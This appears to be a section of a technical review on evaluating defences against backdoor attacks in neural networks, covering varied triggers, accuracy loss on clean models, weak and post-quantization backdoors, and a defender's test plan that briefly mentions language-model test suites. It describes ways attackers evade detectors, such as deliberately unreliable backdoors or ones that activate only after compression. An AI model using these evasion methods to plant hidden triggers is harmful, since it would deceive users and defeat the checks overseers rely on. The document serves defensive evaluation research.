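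Defences that stop a fixed trigger can differ sharply against triggers that vary between samples. In the supplement to the 2022 version of *BackdoorBench*, Wu and colleagues tested anti-backdoor learning and adversarial neuron pruning on CIFAR-10. With anti-backdoor learning, the success rate of a fixed patch fell from 95.0% to 0.0%, but that of input-aware triggers covering about 3% of the image rose from 89.2% to 93.3%. Neuron pruning reduced the success rate to 1.2% for the fixed patch and 5.2% for the input-aware triggers.

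The defence's settings mattered as much as the trigger. When the input-aware trigger covered about 10% of the image, anti-backdoor learning left an attack success rate of 99.8% with its usual loss threshold of 0.5, but 0.3% with a threshold of 0.1. A defender can't choose between these settings by measuring attack success, because that requires the attacker's trigger. To test a defence fairly, evaluators therefore need to fix the settings in advance or choose them using only information a defender would have.

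More poison can make an attack easier to stop. Wu and colleagues often found that, after repairs based on fine-tuning, attack success first rose with the poison rate and then fell sharply. Anti-backdoor learning showed a similar pattern against one clean-label attack: all 500 images it isolated were poisoned at a 10% poison rate, but none were at 5%. A good result at 10% therefore doesn't establish that a defence works against an attacker who poisons less of the data.

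### What a defence does to clean models

Defences can also reduce the accuracy of models that have no backdoor. In the CIFAR-100 experiments by Abad and colleagues, models trained on unpoisoned data averaged about 80% accuracy without a defence, 68.3% after attention distillation, 39.6% after I-BAU and 12.6% after Meta-Sift. Someone who applies a defence as a precaution may therefore lose accuracy when there was no backdoor to remove.

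*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) found that BackdoorBench understates the accuracy lost to repairs for three attacks with varied triggers. Training normally ends with a lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller and improves accuracy. For the warping, input-aware and reduced-colour attacks, BackdoorBench schedules the first reduction for epoch 100, when training stops, so the models are under-trained. A repair that includes fine-tuning makes them more accurate, and therefore seems to cause no loss of accuracy.

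To check this explanation, the researchers changed only the schedule and applied three repairs to models trained on almost no poisoned data. The repairs raised accuracy by an average of 1.84 percentage points with the schedule BackdoorBench uses for the warping attack, but lowered it by 0.78 points with the ordinary schedule. For the fixed-patch attack, swapping the schedules turned a loss of 0.50 points into a gain of 2.08.

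Xu, Xu and Zhu recommend training an unpoisoned twin of each backdoored model with the same recipe, applying the same defence to both and reporting how much accuracy each loses. Their own twins had up to ten poisoned images in their training data, because BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poison rate of zero, but they required the backdoor to work less than 5% of the time. In the fixed-patch tests, seven of eight defences lowered the twin's accuracy, by amounts ranging from 0.13 points for fine-tuning to 5.70 for I-BAU. Anti-backdoor learning ruined most of the twins, because it unlearns the samples it isolates even when they are clean. But it left clean models almost unharmed in the CIFAR-100 tests by Abad and colleagues, so this damage depends on the setting.

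The accuracy lost to a defence also depends on how much clean data the defender has. Fine-pruning reduced an unpoisoned model's accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it. A reader can't compare the accuracy losses in two papers without knowing how much clean data each one used.

Average accuracy can also hide damage to one class. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, define the loss for class c as

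D_c = max(0, A_before − A_after)

where A is the clean accuracy on that class. In one test, they repaired a CIFAR-100 model with input-aware triggers. Attack success fell to 0.05% and average clean accuracy rose by 0.72 points, but the worst class lost between 24 and 26 points in each of three runs. With 100 equal classes, a loss of 25 points in one class lowers the average by only 0.25 points, and gains elsewhere can cancel it. The damaged classes were not always the attacker's target, so a tester should check them all.

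### Weak backdoors and compressed models

Many researchers test defences only on models in which the backdoor works very well. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) reports that an attacker can weaken the signal that trigger searches rely on by deliberately making the backdoor less reliable. In a traffic-sign classifier with a warping trigger, the search method DeBackdoor gave high scores to several classes that were not the target, so no single class stood out.

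A defence can also fail because the model changes after the test. Companies often quantize a model before using it, which means compressing it by storing its weights with fewer bits. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested five defences on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, using a fixed patch and a 10% poison rate. With 32-bit weights, the defences detected the backdoor in two of ten tests. With 8-bit weights, they detected it in none, although the attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time.

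Both detections came from Neural Cleanse, since the other four defences had already failed on the full-precision models. The study therefore shows compression defeating only one working defence. In the original CIFAR-10 model, the target class needed a trigger of size 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1. In the 8-bit version, every class gave the same size, 27.9, so Neural Cleanse had no outlier to find.

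Pandey and Ye attribute this to rounding, which interferes with the search's ability to follow small changes in the model's output. Identical sizes for every class suggest that the search received almost no useful information about the classes. The software they used for compression may be partly responsible. After compression to 4 bits, Neural Cleanse still detected the backdoor in the traffic-sign model but missed it in the CIFAR-10 model, whose clean accuracy had fallen from 90.8% to 52.7%.

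Pandey and Ye recommend running detectors before compression and then checking the exact version that will be deployed. The second check matters because some attackers design backdoors that become active only after compression. The study used one network and no varied triggers, so it is unknown whether compression affects methods such as BAN or Beatrix in the same way.

### A short test plan

A defender can test a method by using an existing benchmark toolkit to plant known backdoors in models trained for their own task. The baseline includes models poisoned at a realistic rate with a fixed patch as the trigger, and as many unpoisoned models as the budget allows. The defender sets the detection threshold on clean data, then keeps the threshold, network and training recipe the same for every test. Each row of the table describes a test in which one property of the trigger is changed.

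| Property | Change from the baseline | What to confirm before using the result |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | A different random patch on each sample, always in the same place | Any of the patches works on any sample |
| Position | The same patch in several places | The backdoor works in each place |
| Reusability | Triggers computed from each input, in a reusable version and an exclusive one | A trigger from another input works in the first version and fails in the second |
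| Source class | The same patch, with cover samples from other classes | The patch rarely works outside the source class |
| Strength | A fainter patch in training than in later use | The full-strength patch works on the trained model |
| Kind of change | A warp for images, or a writing style for text | Other warps or styles have little effect |

For the position test, the training data must contain the patch in several positions. Moving the patch only after training would test how far the backdoor generalises, which varies. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues found that a backdoor trained with a patch in one top corner could respond to the same patch in the other top corner but not in either bottom corner.

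For each row, the tester should record the detection rate, the false-positive rate, attack success before and after the defence, and both average and worst-class clean accuracy. Repeating each test with different random seeds shows how stable the result is. The tester should also repeat the plan at a lower poison rate and with a weaker backdoor. For language models, ToxScreen provides ready-made test models with several kinds of trigger.

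A method that fails only on exclusive triggers can still support a claim that a model has no reusable trigger of the kinds tested. If a method passes every row, the next test should combine varied triggers with randomly chosen cover samples, the combination that defeated SPECTRE. The last test is an adaptive attack on the method's assumption. After a repair, the tester should also check whether a little poisoned data restores the backdoor. The tester should then run the search for alternative triggers that Abad, Franch and colleagues used on both the repaired model and a clean one.
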